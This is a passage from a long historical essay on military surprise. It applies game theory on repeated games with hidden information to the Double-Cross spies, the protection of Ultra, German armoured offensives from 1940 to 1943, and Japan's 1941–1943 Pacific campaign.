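If the informed player hides the state, the opponent plays right and holds the informed player's payoff to 0. If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent holds the payoff to 0 by playing middle in A and left in B. The informed player can do better by choosing top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, then repeating that first choice forever. After seeing top, the opponent thinks A is three times as likely as B, and no reply holds the informed player below an average of 1. Right is no longer safe for the opponent, who still doesn't know enough to find the move that would reduce the payoff to 0.

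The theorem describes very long games. Over N rounds the informed player can collect something extra, and Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values*, gives the total value as

V_N(p) = N × cav u(p) + O(√N).

The last term means the extra gain is at most a constant times the square root of N, the number of rounds. If a war has a hundred times as many rounds, the limit on the extra gain is only ten times as high, so the limit per round falls to a tenth.

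The opponent's beliefs limit how much the informed player can gain from its secret. To gain in a given round, the player must let its move depend on the state, and the extra gain is at most proportional to how far that move shifts the opponent's belief. Suppose there are two states and the opponent initially gives one of them probability p. The squares of the shifts then add up, on average, to at most p(1 − p), because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Over N rounds, the shifts themselves therefore add up, on average, to at most √(N × p(1 − p)). In a long game, an informed player who reveals a little in every round can make this sum grow in proportion to √N, though it stays somewhat below the limit.

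Some secrets cannot be used without revealing a lot at once. Sandomirskiy considers an insider who knows what a share is worth and trades repeatedly with someone who does not. If prices can change by any amount, the insider can adjust offers slightly and reveal little each time, and total profit grows with the square root of the number of trades. If prices move in fixed steps, every profitable offer reveals much of what the insider knows, and total profit stays below a fixed limit however long trading goes on. Many weapons resemble the second market, because a navy cannot fire a new torpedo without revealing much about it. A broken enemy code is more like the first, because a navy can use it to change one convoy's course by a few miles, which reveals little.

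The number of possible secrets matters too. Sandomirskiy (2012), in *Repeated Games of Incomplete Information with Large Sets of States*, shows that the total extra gain can grow faster than the square root of the number of rounds if there are infinitely many possible states, the unlikely ones have enough combined probability, and the players have infinitely many moves to choose from. A victim who has to consider a huge range of possible secrets may learn more slowly, but if the possibilities can be listed one by one, the extra gain per round still shrinks towards zero.

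### When the hidden fact changes

Now suppose the weather decides each night which road is passable, with even odds, and only the attacker knows the result. The defender learns nothing about today's road from yesterday's attack. The attacker can take the passable road every day and earn 1/2 in every round, twice what it earns in the long run with a fixed secret.

Renault's *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side* extends the theorem to hidden facts that follow a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. When the next state doesn't depend even on the present one, Renault calls using the information "free", since new information replaces it each round. In the general case, the long-run value is again a concave hull, but in the non-revealing game the informed player may now reveal the current state, as long as this reveals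 nothing about how the chain will behave in the distant future.

In the two-road game, let ρ be the probability that the same road stays passable the next day. *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* (Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2005) gives the attacker's best strategy and earnings for a range of cases. For ρ between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run value is ρ/(4ρ − 1), which is 0.5 when ρ is 1/2, about 0.43 when ρ is 0.6, and 0.4 when ρ is 2/3. Even when the passable road changes only every three days on average, the attacker keeps more than half of the advantage that a secret that is new each day has over one that never changes.

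Peski and Toikka (2017), in *Value of Persistent Information*, proved that with two such states and any payoffs, the value falls or stays the same as ρ rises from 1/2 towards 1. It also falls as ρ drops below 1/2. If the passable road changes almost every day, the defender can predict it nearly as well as if it never changed. An attacker who deliberately never strikes the same place twice becomes predictable in the same way.

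Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that when the state of the game changes slowly, the informed player's best strategy alternates between revealing information and hiding it. While the player hides information, the opponent's knowledge goes out of date, and the secret regains some of its value. A planner following this strategy would exploit a source of surprise, leave it alone for a while, and then exploit it again.

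Change can hurt the owner of a secret. Peski and Toikka describe a game with three states in which the informed player does best to reveal whether the state is 3, while hiding whether it is 1 or 2. The player loses nothing by doing this if the state is fixed, but if state 3 tends to turn into state 2, revealing state 3 helps the opponent predict the next round, and the informed player earns less.

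### Expendable and renewable sources

An *expendable source* of surprise is largely used up once the victim has seen it. A *renewable source* can produce new surprises after the victim has seen earlier ones. Many real sources combine a fixed secret with a changing one. Renault separates long-term information about which group of states the chain will stay in from short-term information about its current state. For a broken code, the long-term secret is that the codebreaker can read it, and the short-term secret is what today's messages contain. The codebreaker can keep using the messages as long as doing so does not reveal that the code is broken.

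| Source | What the victim learns from one use | What the owner can renew | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | What it does, and how it works if the victim recovers one | Little, without a redesign | Expendable |
| Broken code | That the enemy was lucky or well informed | The messages, every day | Renewable until the victim suspects the code |
| Double agent | Whether one report was true | The reports | Renewable until the victim suspects the agent |
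| Deception plan | That the story was false, usually when the real attack comes | The story, if the victim still trusts the channels | Expendable |
| Random choice of time and place | Where and when one attack came | The choice, every time | Renewable |
| Research organisation | The latest method, and hints about the next | The methods | Renewable while new methods differ from old ones |

A weapon can lose its surprise when the enemy recovers a single example. In November 1939 a German aircraft dropped a magnetic mine on mudflats near Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary. British naval officers took it apart, and the navy learned enough to protect ships by reducing their magnetic fields. Magnetic mines were no longer a surprise, but Germany kept laying them, and they still sank ships and forced the British to keep sweeping.

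Choosing the time and place at random comes closest to the free use that Renault describes. But the attacker can choose only among places it can reach, and the defender may know which places those are. In the two-road game, the attack fails half the time even when the defender has learned nothing about which road the attacker chose.

How well a research organisation can keep producing surprise depends on how hard its next method is to guess from its last. In 1940 German bombers found their targets at night with a radio beam called Knickebein. When the British began to jam it, the Germans relied more on two other systems, X-Gerät and Y-Gerät, which worked differently but also used radio signals. The British scientists who had dealt with Knickebein were already listening for them. In the terms of the Markov game, ρ was well above 1/2. The victim can also attack the organisation itself, as British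 bombers did in August 1943 at Peenemünde, where German engineers were developing the V-2 rocket.

### The Double-Cross system

Germany began landing spies in Britain in numbers in the autumn of 1940. MI5, the British security service, caught nearly all of them and offered some the chance to work for Britain instead of facing trial and probable execution. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee, chaired by the Oxford historian John Masterman, decided what these agents could tell their German controllers. The committee's name came from the Roman numeral XX, which is also a double cross.

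To make the agents believable, the committee had to give Germany a lot of true information. It looked for facts that were harmless, that Germany probably knew already, or that would arrive too late. The most successful agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo. He had sent Germany invented reports from Lisbon, pretending to be in Britain, before MI5 brought him to London in 1942. Before the Allied landings in North Africa that November, Garbo wrote a letter with accurate news of a convoy. The postmark was from before the landings, but the British made sure that the letter reached the Germans afterward. His German controllers regretted the delay and praised the report.

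A double agent could be exposed by what he failed to report as well as by a false report. Garbo had invented a network of sub-agents, one of whom supposedly lived near Liverpool, where he should have seen the North African invasion fleet gathering. So MI5 made up an illness and death for him and placed a death notice in a local newspaper. The Germans sent money for his widow.

By the middle of 1942 MI5 was confident that it controlled every German agent in Britain. British codebreakers were also reading the messages of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, and could see which reports it believed. The Twenty Committee could therefore often check what its opponent believed, whereas an informed player in Aumann and Maschler's game has to calculate it. This let the committee drop a failing story before it did much damage.

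The committee saved its agents for a large operation, much as it would have done under a threshold rule. In the spring of 1944 the agents helped to create an imaginary army group in south-east England, under the American general George Patton, which seemed ready to invade the Pas de Calais. In the early hours of June 6, Garbo's radio operator tried to send Madrid a warning of the Normandy landings, timed to come too late to help the Germans. Nobody in Madrid answered until later in the morning, so the warning arrived even later than planned, and Garbo could complain that the Germans had wasted his work. On June 9 he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come.

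The message reached the German high command, which kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Garbo's influence on this decision is uncertain, because Hitler and his generals already expected a second landing, and false radio traffic and other agents' reports also suggested one. It is clearer that the Germans still trusted him after the landing he predicted did not come. The agents told them that the Allies had sent much of Patton's force to Normandy as reinforcements instead. In late July Garbo's German controllers told him that he had won the Iron Cross. That summer British-controlled agents were also misreporting where flying bombs had fallen, so that the German crews would aim short of central London.

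The Double-Cross agents could be used to surprise the Germans more than once, but all of them depended on the same secret, that the British controlled them. In the spring of 1944 the Germans kidnapped Johann Jebsen, an Abwehr officer in Lisbon who was secretly helping the British and knew that Dusko Popov, an important agent, was working for them. If Jebsen had revealed this, the Germans could have gone on to suspect every agent whose reports agreed with Popov's. He apparently didn't tell them.

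The Abwehr was also unusually easy to deceive, because its officers owed their standing to their agents and had little reason to expose them. But the British were no better at detecting the same trick, even though they were using it at home. From 1942 the Germans ran captured agents of Britain's Special Operations Executive in the Netherlands, and London sent about fifty more into German hands, although messages arrived without the security checks that should have shown that an agent was free.

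### Protecting Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, above all those of the German Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in the 1930s, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park were regularly reading German air force messages by the summer of 1940. Germany changed the machine's settings every day, so the codebreakers had to work them out again each day, but the machine's weaknesses and its operators' habits lasted much longer.

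The British restricted Ultra to a small number of people and told commanders not to act on it unless the enemy could explain the action in some other way. In the Mediterranean, aircraft from Malta flew over Axis supply convoys before an attack so that the crews would see them and blame reconnaissance. F. W. Winterbotham, an air force officer who helped organise the distribution of Ultra, later described a British attack on a convoy in fog, when no aircraft could have found it. London then sent a message thanking an imaginary agent in Naples, in a cipher that it expected the Germans to read.

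In the theory's terms, a cover story makes each use shift the enemy's belief less, but only while other explanations remain plausible. In June 1941, after the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*, the Royal Navy used decrypts to hunt German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty left two ships off the target list so that the losses would look less systematic, but British warships found both by chance. The German navy investigated and concluded that Enigma was secure.

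German officers investigated several times during the war whether Enigma had been broken, but usually blamed spies, radar or direction-finding. Their suspicion still did the British some harm. In February 1942 the Atlantic submarines began to use an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for about ten months. The Germans added the rotor as a precaution, without knowing about the break, but during those months it helped them nearly as much as knowing would have.

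Germany had a similar secret, because its naval codebreakers were reading the Allies' convoy cipher. Sorin explains that when both sides hold secrets, each would prefer to reveal its own only after exhausting the other's, and an endless game may then have no value that both can guarantee. Gensbittel and Renault (2018) proved in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* that long finite games still approach a definite value when the two secrets change independently. Britain had the better position. Ultra helped to show that the convoy cipher was insecure, and the Allies replaced it in June 1943. The replacement gave little away because navies change ciphers routinely.

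The story that Churchill's government sacrificed Coventry to protect Ultra is probably false. Winterbotham wrote in *The Ultra Secret* (1974) that on the afternoon of November 14, 1940, a decrypt named the city as the target, hours before German bombers destroyed its centre and killed more than 500 people.

The surviving evidence is against Winterbotham's account. Decrypts in the days before the raid described a large attack under the code name Moonlight Sonata, but did not identify Coventry in terms the British understood. Intelligence officers thought London a more likely target. Churchill's staff remembered that he turned back from a trip to the country that afternoon because he expected London to be attacked. The British official history of wartime intelligence, by Harry Hinsley and colleagues, also rejected Winterbotham's account.

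The air force did try to defend the city. British listeners found that afternoon that the German radio beams crossed over Coventry. Fighters flew more than a hundred sorties, almost without result, and the jamming failed because the operators had set their transmitters to the wrong tone. Britain could have explained a stronger defence by saying that it had detected the beams, without exposing Ultra. This weakens the supposed motive for sacrificing the city.

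### What suspicion costs the victim

It can be reasonable for a victim of repeated deception to keep listening to a source that often lies. Suppose acting on a true report gains the victim 10 points and acting on a false one loses 5. Acting is then worthwhile on average if more than a third of such reports are true, since a third of 10 equals two thirds of 5. The danger is judging important reports by the source's record on minor ones. Garbo told the truth about many small things, and the Germans trusted him about the invasion.

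A victim that ignores every report from spies can no longer be deceived by a double agent, but it also gives up whatever honest spies might have told it. In 1943 and 1944 the valet of the British ambassador in Turkey sold photographs of secret documents to the Germans, who gave him the code name Cicero. The documents were genuine, but Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, suspected a British trick, and Germany made little use of them.

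Soviet intelligence made a similar mistake about the Cambridge spies, a group of British officials who were among its best sources. The spies kept reporting that Britain had no important agents in the Soviet Union, which Moscow found impossible to believe. In 1943 it wrongly concluded that they were probably part of a British deception and sent a team to London to watch them. Moscow doubted their true reports because it expected Britain to be spying as actively as the Soviet Union was.

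Suspicion can also keep harming the victim after the deception that caused it has ended. Kim Philby, one of the Cambridge spies, had been a trusted friend of James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence. After Philby fled to Moscow in 1963, Angleton became even more convinced that Soviet deception was everywhere. The CIA confined Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector, for more than three years because Angleton and others thought Moscow had sent him, but it later accepted him as genuine. In the meantime, the agency's search for traitors had damaged the careers of loyal officers and made it harder to recruit Soviet agents.

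## Case history: German armoured offensives from 1940 to 1943

Unlike a double agent, a method of attack may keep working for years after the enemy discovers it. Germany attacked with massed tanks and aircraft in Poland in 1939, France in 1940, and the Soviet Union in 1941 and 1942, and broke through quickly each time. When it tried again near the Russian city of Kursk in July 1943, the Red Army stopped it.

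### What surprised the Allies in May 1940

The Allies knew that an attack was coming. They had been at war with Germany since September 1939 and expected to meet its army in Belgium. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* also gives them the larger force on the western front in the spring of 1940, with 151 divisions to Germany's 135. Nearly all the German tanks were worse than the Allied ones, according to HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, a review of a leading German study of the campaign.

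Germany had just used tanks and aircraft together against Poland, so this method was not new either. But Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* reports that French commanders and several German generals thought the Polish campaign was no guide to a war in the west. Those German generals assumed French fortifications would stop the tanks.

The place of the attack did surprise the Allies. Germany first planned to go through central Belgium, much as the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, expected. In January 1940 the Belgians obtained information about this plan by chance. According to the New York Review of Books review of Ernest May's history *Strange Victory*, the leak confirmed Gamelin's view, while the Germans responded by moving their main attack south to the Ardennes. The French thought these wooded hills impassable for a modern army. A weaker German force went into Belgium as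 a decoy, and the best Allied troops advanced to meet it. The leaked plan probably misled the Allies more than a forgery would have, because it had been genuine.

South of the Ardennes, the river Meuse runs past the town of Sedan. Charles Huntziger, who commanded the French army in that area, said on May 7 that he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, a passage by the German officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, describes how this belief weakened the defences. The single division at Sedan consisted mainly of reservists, most of them over thirty, who had spent the winter building bunkers instead of training. Many of the bunkers still had no shutters for their gun ports. There were no bunkers along a 1.5-kilometre stretch where the Germans later made their main crossing.

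The division had 422 mines, or about 20 for each kilometre of river. Almost none were in the ground when the German tanks broke out on May 14, because the French had dug most of them up for greasing. Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament, had toured the sector in March and warned the government that the defences there were rudimentary, but Huntziger answered that there was nothing urgent to do.

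German infantry crossed the Meuse on May 13, three days after the offensive began. They had rehearsed on the Moselle, where one regimental commander kept his men practising until every one could handle a rubber boat. Even so, Jennings (2024), in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, calls the crossings precarious and says the French almost prevented them. The attackers then drove on towards the English Channel, using dive-bombers in place of their heavy artillery, which by First World War standards they should have waited for.

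The French never caught up with this pace. According to a HistoryNet review, Germany had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as France. German units typically acted on an order within minutes, while French units rarely took less than two or three days. When Maxime Weygand replaced Gamelin during the battle, he moved into a headquarters with one telephone, whose operator took a two-hour lunch break. Within days the French knew where the main attack was, but they could not act on this before the Germans had moved again.

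### Frieser's argument against a blitzkrieg doctrine

For decades most historians thought that Germany had developed a doctrine of *blitzkrieg*, or lightning war, before 1940 and then carried it out. Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013; first published in German in 1995) rejects this view. In the preface, reproduced in *The Blitzkrieg Legend by Karl-Heinz Frieser* on the forum The Few Good Men, Frieser says he started from the accepted theory but found in the military archives that the 1940 campaign had not gone as planned.

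According to the publisher's summary of the 2022 German edition, *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, German leaders expected years of fighting and had organised their economy and forces for it. Tooze adds in *Germany's new form of war* that Hitler backed the first plan for the 1940 offensive with a huge ammunition programme, and that the army high command initially rejected the riskier plan that replaced it. The tank commander Heinz Guderian broke out of Sedan against instructions from the army's chief of staff. When his superiors later ordered a halt, he kept going and reported the advance as a reconnaissance in force.

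A German military weekly defined "blitzkrieg" in 1938 as a strategic surprise attack with armour, aircraft and airborne troops. But such uses were rare before the war, according to a passage on Weapons and Warfare, and the word became important only through propaganda, especially after the victory over France.

Quarterly Review objects that Guderian had set out most of the method in his 1937 book *Achtung – Panzer!*. In a memorandum of October 1939, Hitler also called for armoured breakthroughs at weak points to stop the enemy from forming a new front. Officers like Guderian were doing what the army had trained them to do, since German commanders set a task and left the method to the officer carrying it out.

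The Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* agrees with Frieser and criticizes defenders of the older view for relying on Guderian's self-serving postwar memoir. That criticism is fair, but it does not apply to a book and a memorandum written before the campaign. Frieser seems to be right that nobody had planned a six-week war, and Quarterly Review seems to be right that the fighting methods were deliberate. This combination made the outcome hard to predict. French officers could have read Guderian's book, but they could not have learned from it how far he would go, because his own superiors didn't know either.

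### No time to adapt

According to a review in the magazine America, Ernest May's *Strange Victory* holds that France lost the war in four days, between May 10 and May 14, 1940. By May 20 German tanks had reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Even a response in sixteen days, the time the Allies took with the Foxer noisemaker, would have come too late.

In 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, made a strategic mistake as disastrous as Gamelin's in 1940, but Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* points out that he had time to put it right. Gamelin had much less time, and he had no strategic reserve because he had sent it to Belgium.

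According to Publishers Weekly's review, May's *Strange Victory* argues that German army intelligence expected the French and British high commands to react slowly to a large surprise, and that this was a major reason for choosing the Ardennes. The plan only had to work until France fell, so the planners didn't need a method that would keep working after the French understood it.

May believes that France might well have won if it had foreseen the attack. On May 13 French tanks briefly got the better of German ones at Hannut in Belgium. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books replies that the French tanks there belonged to France's best armoured units and faced some of Germany's weaker tanks, and that even with warning France would have had no reserve and an inefficient chain of command. On either view, France's collapse is not a test of adaptation, because the army lost within six weeks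 and so showed only that it did not adapt in that time.

### The Red Army's two years of learning

The Soviet Union had longer to prepare. The military theorist Georgii Isserson finished a study of Germany's new way of fighting in June 1940. Crow (1985) explains in *An Operational Level Analysis of Soviet Armored Formations in the Deliberate Defense* that Soviet generals drew their own lesson from the fall of France. In early 1941 the army set out to create 29 mechanised corps. The generals had recognised what made the German method strong, but their reform was only half finished when Germany invaded in June 1941, and the corps did not yet have enough equipment or experienced leaders. The Red Army had abolished them by the middle of July.

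Soviet commanders had thought mostly about attacking. David Glantz's *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943* (1986) notes that the Red Army's field regulations of 1936 gave defence about 20 pages out of 300, and describes the consequences. In the summer of 1941, divisions at half strength or little more tried to hold fronts of 14 to 20 kilometres. They had few trenches and left gaps between positions, which German tanks drove through.

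| | Summer 1941 | November 1942 | Kursk, July 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the defence | 3–5 km | About 5 km | 15–20 km |
| Guns and mortars per km of front | 3 | 20 | 18–30 |
| Anti-tank guns per km | Almost none | 2–5 | 5–8 |
| Anti-tank mines per km | Almost none | 300–750 | 1,500 |

Most of these figures come directly from Glantz. The depth and mine figures for November 1942 are inferred from his comparisons between Kursk and Stalingrad. The anti-tank gun figure for Kursk is an estimate based on a full-strength division, which had 48 of these guns for a front of 6 to 9 kilometres. The depths for 1941 and 1942 are for a single division, while at Kursk a corps placed two divisions in front and a third behind them.

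The number of guns and mortars per kilometre rose sharply by November 1942 but not much after that. The later improvement came mainly from greater depth, more mines and a better arrangement of the anti-tank guns. Soviet commanders grouped four to six of these guns with infantry, anti-tank rifles and machine guns in each strongpoint. A division had nine to twelve strongpoints, placed along the routes tanks were likely to take.

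Defence in depth slowed a breakthrough. The second belt lay 10 to 15 kilometres behind the first, so an attacker who had taken the first had to regroup and move artillery before attacking the second. The defender could use that time to bring up reserves, which Gamelin had been unable to do in 1940.

To stop German armoured offensives, the Red Army needed more weapons, and thousands of its officers had to learn to use them together, but it needed no new invention. In November 1942 the General Staff ordered the systematic collection of war experience. Its officers studied what had gone wrong in earlier battles, wrote new instructions, and explained the faults to the lower ranks. Instructions issued in April 1943 set out the trench systems that the troops dug at Kursk.

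The Soviet army's progress in defending against armour was uneven. In early February 1943 the last of the German Sixth Army surrendered at Stalingrad, and Soviet armies pushed west into the Donbas, the industrial region of eastern Ukraine. German armoured forces under Erich von Manstein then counterattacked and had retaken the city of Kharkov by mid-March. Glantz attributes defeats like this one to Soviet divisions that still had only one belt of defences and few anti-tank weapons. But the Soviet armies had also been attacking for months and had advanced too far from their supplies, so they had little chance to dig in, and even an army that knows how to defend itself may lose if it is attacked while advancing.

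### How British and American forces learned

In the North African desert, British tank units at first attacked German tanks directly. The German commander, Erwin Rommel, often drew the British tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns, including 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns. Hitler's 1939 memorandum had already recommended using these anti-aircraft guns against tanks. In June 1941, the British lost about half their tanks in a three-day offensive near the Egyptian border.

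The standard British anti-tank gun, the 2-pounder, was effective only at short range. The more powerful 6-pounder began to reach the desert in the spring of 1942, too late to make much difference at Gazala, in Libya, that May. The British had more tanks there than Rommel and knew an attack was coming. But their infantry held separate fortified "boxes", some too far apart to support one another, and their armoured brigades went into action one after another. Rommel drove round the southern end of the line, won the battle, and captured the port of Tobruk in June.

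At the end of August Rommel attacked again at Alam el Halfa, in Egypt. The new British commander, Bernard Montgomery, knew the outline of the plan from decrypted German messages. He put tanks and anti-tank guns in prepared positions on a ridge and ordered the tanks not to chase the enemy. The Germans, who were also short of fuel and under constant air attack, gave up within a few days. In March 1943 Rommel attacked at Medenine, in Tunisia. The British again knew beforehand and had several hundred anti-tank guns waiting. Rommel lost about 50 of his roughly 150 tanks in a day.

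The British had taken about seventeen months to learn how to stop German armoured attacks, from Rommel's first offensive in March 1941 to Alam el Halfa. American troops learned faster. In mid-February 1943 they lost nearly a hundred tanks in two days at Sidi Bou Zid, in Tunisia, partly because they counterattacked across open ground into German guns. On March 23, at El Guettar, an American infantry division with artillery, mines and tank destroyers stopped a German armoured division and disabled about 30 of its tanks.

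The Americans faced one weakened division, a smaller test than the British had faced. They also had effective weapons from the start and could draw on two years of British experience. Still, they adapted in the five weeks between the two battles, which suggests that an army can adapt quickly when its main faults are in command and tactics and it does not have to wait for equipment.

### Kursk, July 1943

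After the fighting in the Donbas, the front bulged westward around Kursk. Germany planned to cut off the bulge with attacks from the north and south. Hitler spent months debating the plan and rebuilding his armoured forces, which gave Soviet soldiers and civilians time to dig defences.

The attack at Kursk began on July 5. In the north, Germany had more than 1,200 tanks and self-propelled guns on a front of less than 30 kilometres. Small Soviet engineer units laid new mines in the path of the tanks during the battle, including 9,000 on July 6 alone. After seven days the Germans had advanced only 2 to 12 kilometres. Accounts that give 12 kilometres as the limit of the German advance at Kursk describe this northern attack and leave out the southern one.

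In the south, about 1,500 German tanks and assault guns broke through the Soviet defences in two places. The deepest advance, of roughly 35 kilometres, met a fresh Soviet tank army near the village of Prokhorovka on July 12, and the Germans began to withdraw soon afterwards. Glantz wrote that this tank battle broke the German assault. Later historians, using German records, found that the Soviets lost far more tanks there than the Germans did. The deep defences and the reserves behind them probably did more to stop the southern attack than German tank losses at Prokhorovka.

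German tanks could still break through a Soviet division in 1943, but the new defences meant that they took longer to do it, suffered heavier losses, and found more defences on the other side. The 78th Guards Rifle Division, with fewer than 8,000 men, faced some 300 German tanks on the first day and over 400 on the second. The Germans broke it in two days and inflicted losses of perhaps 40 percent, but by then the Soviet command had moved other divisions in behind it.

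### Why the German attack failed

Crow reports that a spy in the German high command gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the attack at Kursk. This warning mattered because the Red Army could not have laid 1,500 anti-tank mines per kilometre along the whole eastern front, and divisions in less important sectors held fronts of 25 kilometres. According to Glantz, the Germans knew the Soviets expected the attack and went ahead anyway. Kursk therefore tested German armour with almost no surprise about place or date, and it cannot show how the Red Army would have done against an attack somewhere else.

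But knowing about an attack in advance was not enough to defeat it. Crow adds that the Soviet command still misread important parts of the German plan, which nearly led to disaster in the south. The British knew an attack was coming at Gazala and still lost. Stalin received many warnings before June 1941 and didn't believe them, but even if he had, the Red Army did not yet know how to build the defences it used in 1943.

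*Nature of the German Army*, on the site WW2History, argues that blitzkrieg worked against fairly small, unprepared enemies in confined areas, and failed against a huge country that could build its own armoured forces. Soviet production certainly made the defences at Kursk possible. The two Soviet army groups in the bulge had about 3,300 tanks and self-propelled guns against about 2,700 German ones, and a third army group behind them had 1,600 more. But Glantz notes that the Soviets had outnumbered the Germans before and still couldn't stop an offensive in its early stages.

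*The Roots of Soviet Victory* (Howard, 2003) offers a rough way to separate these causes by comparing the winter campaign of 1942–43 with the summer of 1943. The senior commanders, the balance of forces and much of the ground were about the same, but the winter campaign ended in a Soviet setback and the summer one in a major Soviet victory. This is evidence against explaining the change by numbers alone. It is weaker evidence for better Soviet tactics, because the Red Army was attacking when Manstein struck in February and had months to prepare before July.

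German losses also played a part, more through a shortage of infantry than of tanks. Germany had more tanks and assault guns for the attack on Kursk than the roughly 2,400 tanks it had used in the western campaign of 1940. But Crow explains that Manstein sent tanks in first in the south because he had too few infantrymen to open the way. The northern attack was led by infantry, as was conventional, and did worse, so a lack of infantry cannot by itself explain the failure.

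The best explanation is that the Soviet Union had learned to use advantages it already had in part. Its commanders needed foreknowledge and industrial production to build such dense defences in the right place, but they would probably have used the same men and guns much less well without the experience gained over two years of heavy losses.

At Kursk in July 1943, about 25 months after the German invasion, the Red Army for the first time stopped a large German armoured offensive before it could break into open country. Earlier German offensives had failed outside Moscow in December 1941 and at Stalingrad a year later, but only after advancing hundreds of kilometres and inflicting enormous Soviet losses. Retaking the territory Germany had won with such offensives took longer. By October 1943 Soviet armies had driven the Germans back to the Dnieper, but Germany still held Belarus and much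 of western Ukraine. The Allies did not free Paris until August 1944, more than a year after Kursk.

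## Case history: Japan's opening offensive and the American response, 1941 to 1943

Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, and won nearly every major battle in the Pacific for the next six months. One American officer had worked out a defence against Japan's best fighter before the war began. But the US Navy kept losing ships to Japan's best torpedo and didn't learn to cope with it until the summer of 1943. The main reason for the difference was that the Americans could see more of how the fighter performed than of how the torpedo did.

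### What Pearl Harbor depended on

The raid used six aircraft carriers as a single striking force. American intelligence had little chance to foresee this, because the Japanese had only just decided on it. Pyke (2016) explains in *Blinded by the Rising Sun* that Japanese officers argued for years over whether carriers should attack on their own or support the battleships. The navy first combined its carrier divisions into one fleet in April 1941, and the force that attacked Hawaii took its final form only that September.

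The Japanese also needed a torpedo that would work in a harbour about 12 metres deep. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft normally plunged much deeper than that before levelling off, and would have hit the bottom. Japanese engineers added wooden fins that kept the plunge shallow, and the last of the new torpedoes reached the carriers shortly before they sailed. In February 1941 the US Navy Department had told the fleet's commander, Husband Kimmel, that torpedo planes needed at least 23 metres of water. It qualified this advice in June, but the battleships still had no nets around them in December.

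The carriers left the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, on November 26 and crossed an empty part of the Pacific without using their radios. American radio monitors lost track of them. Washington had warned Kimmel that war was close, but it expected Japan to strike in South-East Asia. Two senior air officers in Hawaii had written in March that an air attack from carriers was the most likely and most dangerous threat to Oahu. On the morning of the raid, radar operators detected the first wave of aircraft more than 200 kilometres away, but the officer they telephoned assumed they were American bombers due from California.

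The advantage of surprise shrank within an hour. The first wave of about 180 aircraft lost nine. The slightly smaller second wave lost 20 because American gunners were now at their posts. The Japanese commander, Chuichi Nagumo, decided against another strike.

The attack killed 2,403 Americans, sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour and destroyed nearly 190 aircraft. It missed the Pacific Fleet's three carriers, which were elsewhere, and left the fuel tanks, repair yards and submarine base almost untouched. The navy eventually returned six of the battleships to service. The attack also ended American reluctance to enter the war, the kind of reaction to success that Luttwak describes.

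### Conquest, Coral Sea and Midway

Later the same day, Japanese aircraft caught American bombers on the ground in the Philippines. The escorting fighters had flown about 800 kilometres from Taiwan, so far that some American officers thought they had come from carriers. Hong Kong fell in December, Singapore in February 1942, and Java and Rangoon in March. The last large American garrison in the Philippines surrendered on May 6. After the first days the defenders knew they were at war, and they went on losing largely because they were scattered and had too few aircraft, rather than because they were surprised.

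In the next two battles, the Americans had better information. Their codebreakers could read parts of Japan's main naval code and learned that an invasion force was heading for Port Moresby, in New Guinea. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific Fleet's new commander, sent two carriers to the Coral Sea to meet it. On May 7 and 8 the Americans lost the large carrier *Lexington* and the Japanese lost a small one, but the invasion force turned back. Two large Japanese carriers also missed the next operation, one because of bomb damage and the other because it had lost too many aircraft and crews.

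Japan next planned to attack Midway, an atoll north-west of Hawaii. The codebreakers had seen a target called "AF" in Japanese messages. To check that this meant Midway, they had the base report without encryption that its water plant had broken down, and they soon read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Nimitz had three carriers waiting when four Japanese carriers attacked on June 4.

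The American attack was still badly coordinated. The three U.S. carriers sent 41 torpedo planes. The Japanese shot down most of them, and Japanese records show no torpedo hits. John Thach, who led the fighters escorting one torpedo squadron, recalled in a U.S. Naval Institute account that his group drew most of the defending fighters minutes before the dive-bombers arrived. The dive-bombers set three Japanese carriers on fire almost at once, and others hit the fourth that afternoon.

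The Americans had now surprised Japan twice in a month by reading the same code. The *Chicago Tribune* then published a story suggesting that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan, but Japan apparently did not notice. Japan's routine change of code just before Midway did more harm to the codebreakers, who could read much less that summer.

At Midway, Japan lost the carriers it needed for further large conquests, but the defeat did not free the places it had already taken. Japan still held Singapore and Java when it surrendered in August 1945, more than three years after capturing them.

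### The Zero and Thach's weave

The escort over the Philippines flew Zeros, light naval fighters built by Mitsubishi. Pyke explains that Japan had trouble making powerful engines, so the designer, Jiro Horikoshi, saved weight by leaving out armour and self-sealing fuel tanks. The Zero could outclimb and outturn American naval fighters and fly much farther, but it caught fire easily and handled poorly at high speed.

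The Zero had been fighting in China since 1940, so its existence was no secret, but many Americans did not believe what they heard about it. In January 1941 the Japanese let an American naval attaché sit in the cockpit of one at an exhibition. Pyke reports that some readers of the attaché's account accused him of exaggerating the aircraft's speed and understating its weight. They were convinced that Japan could only copy foreign designs. In July, an American officer misread reports from China and concluded that the Zero turned badly.

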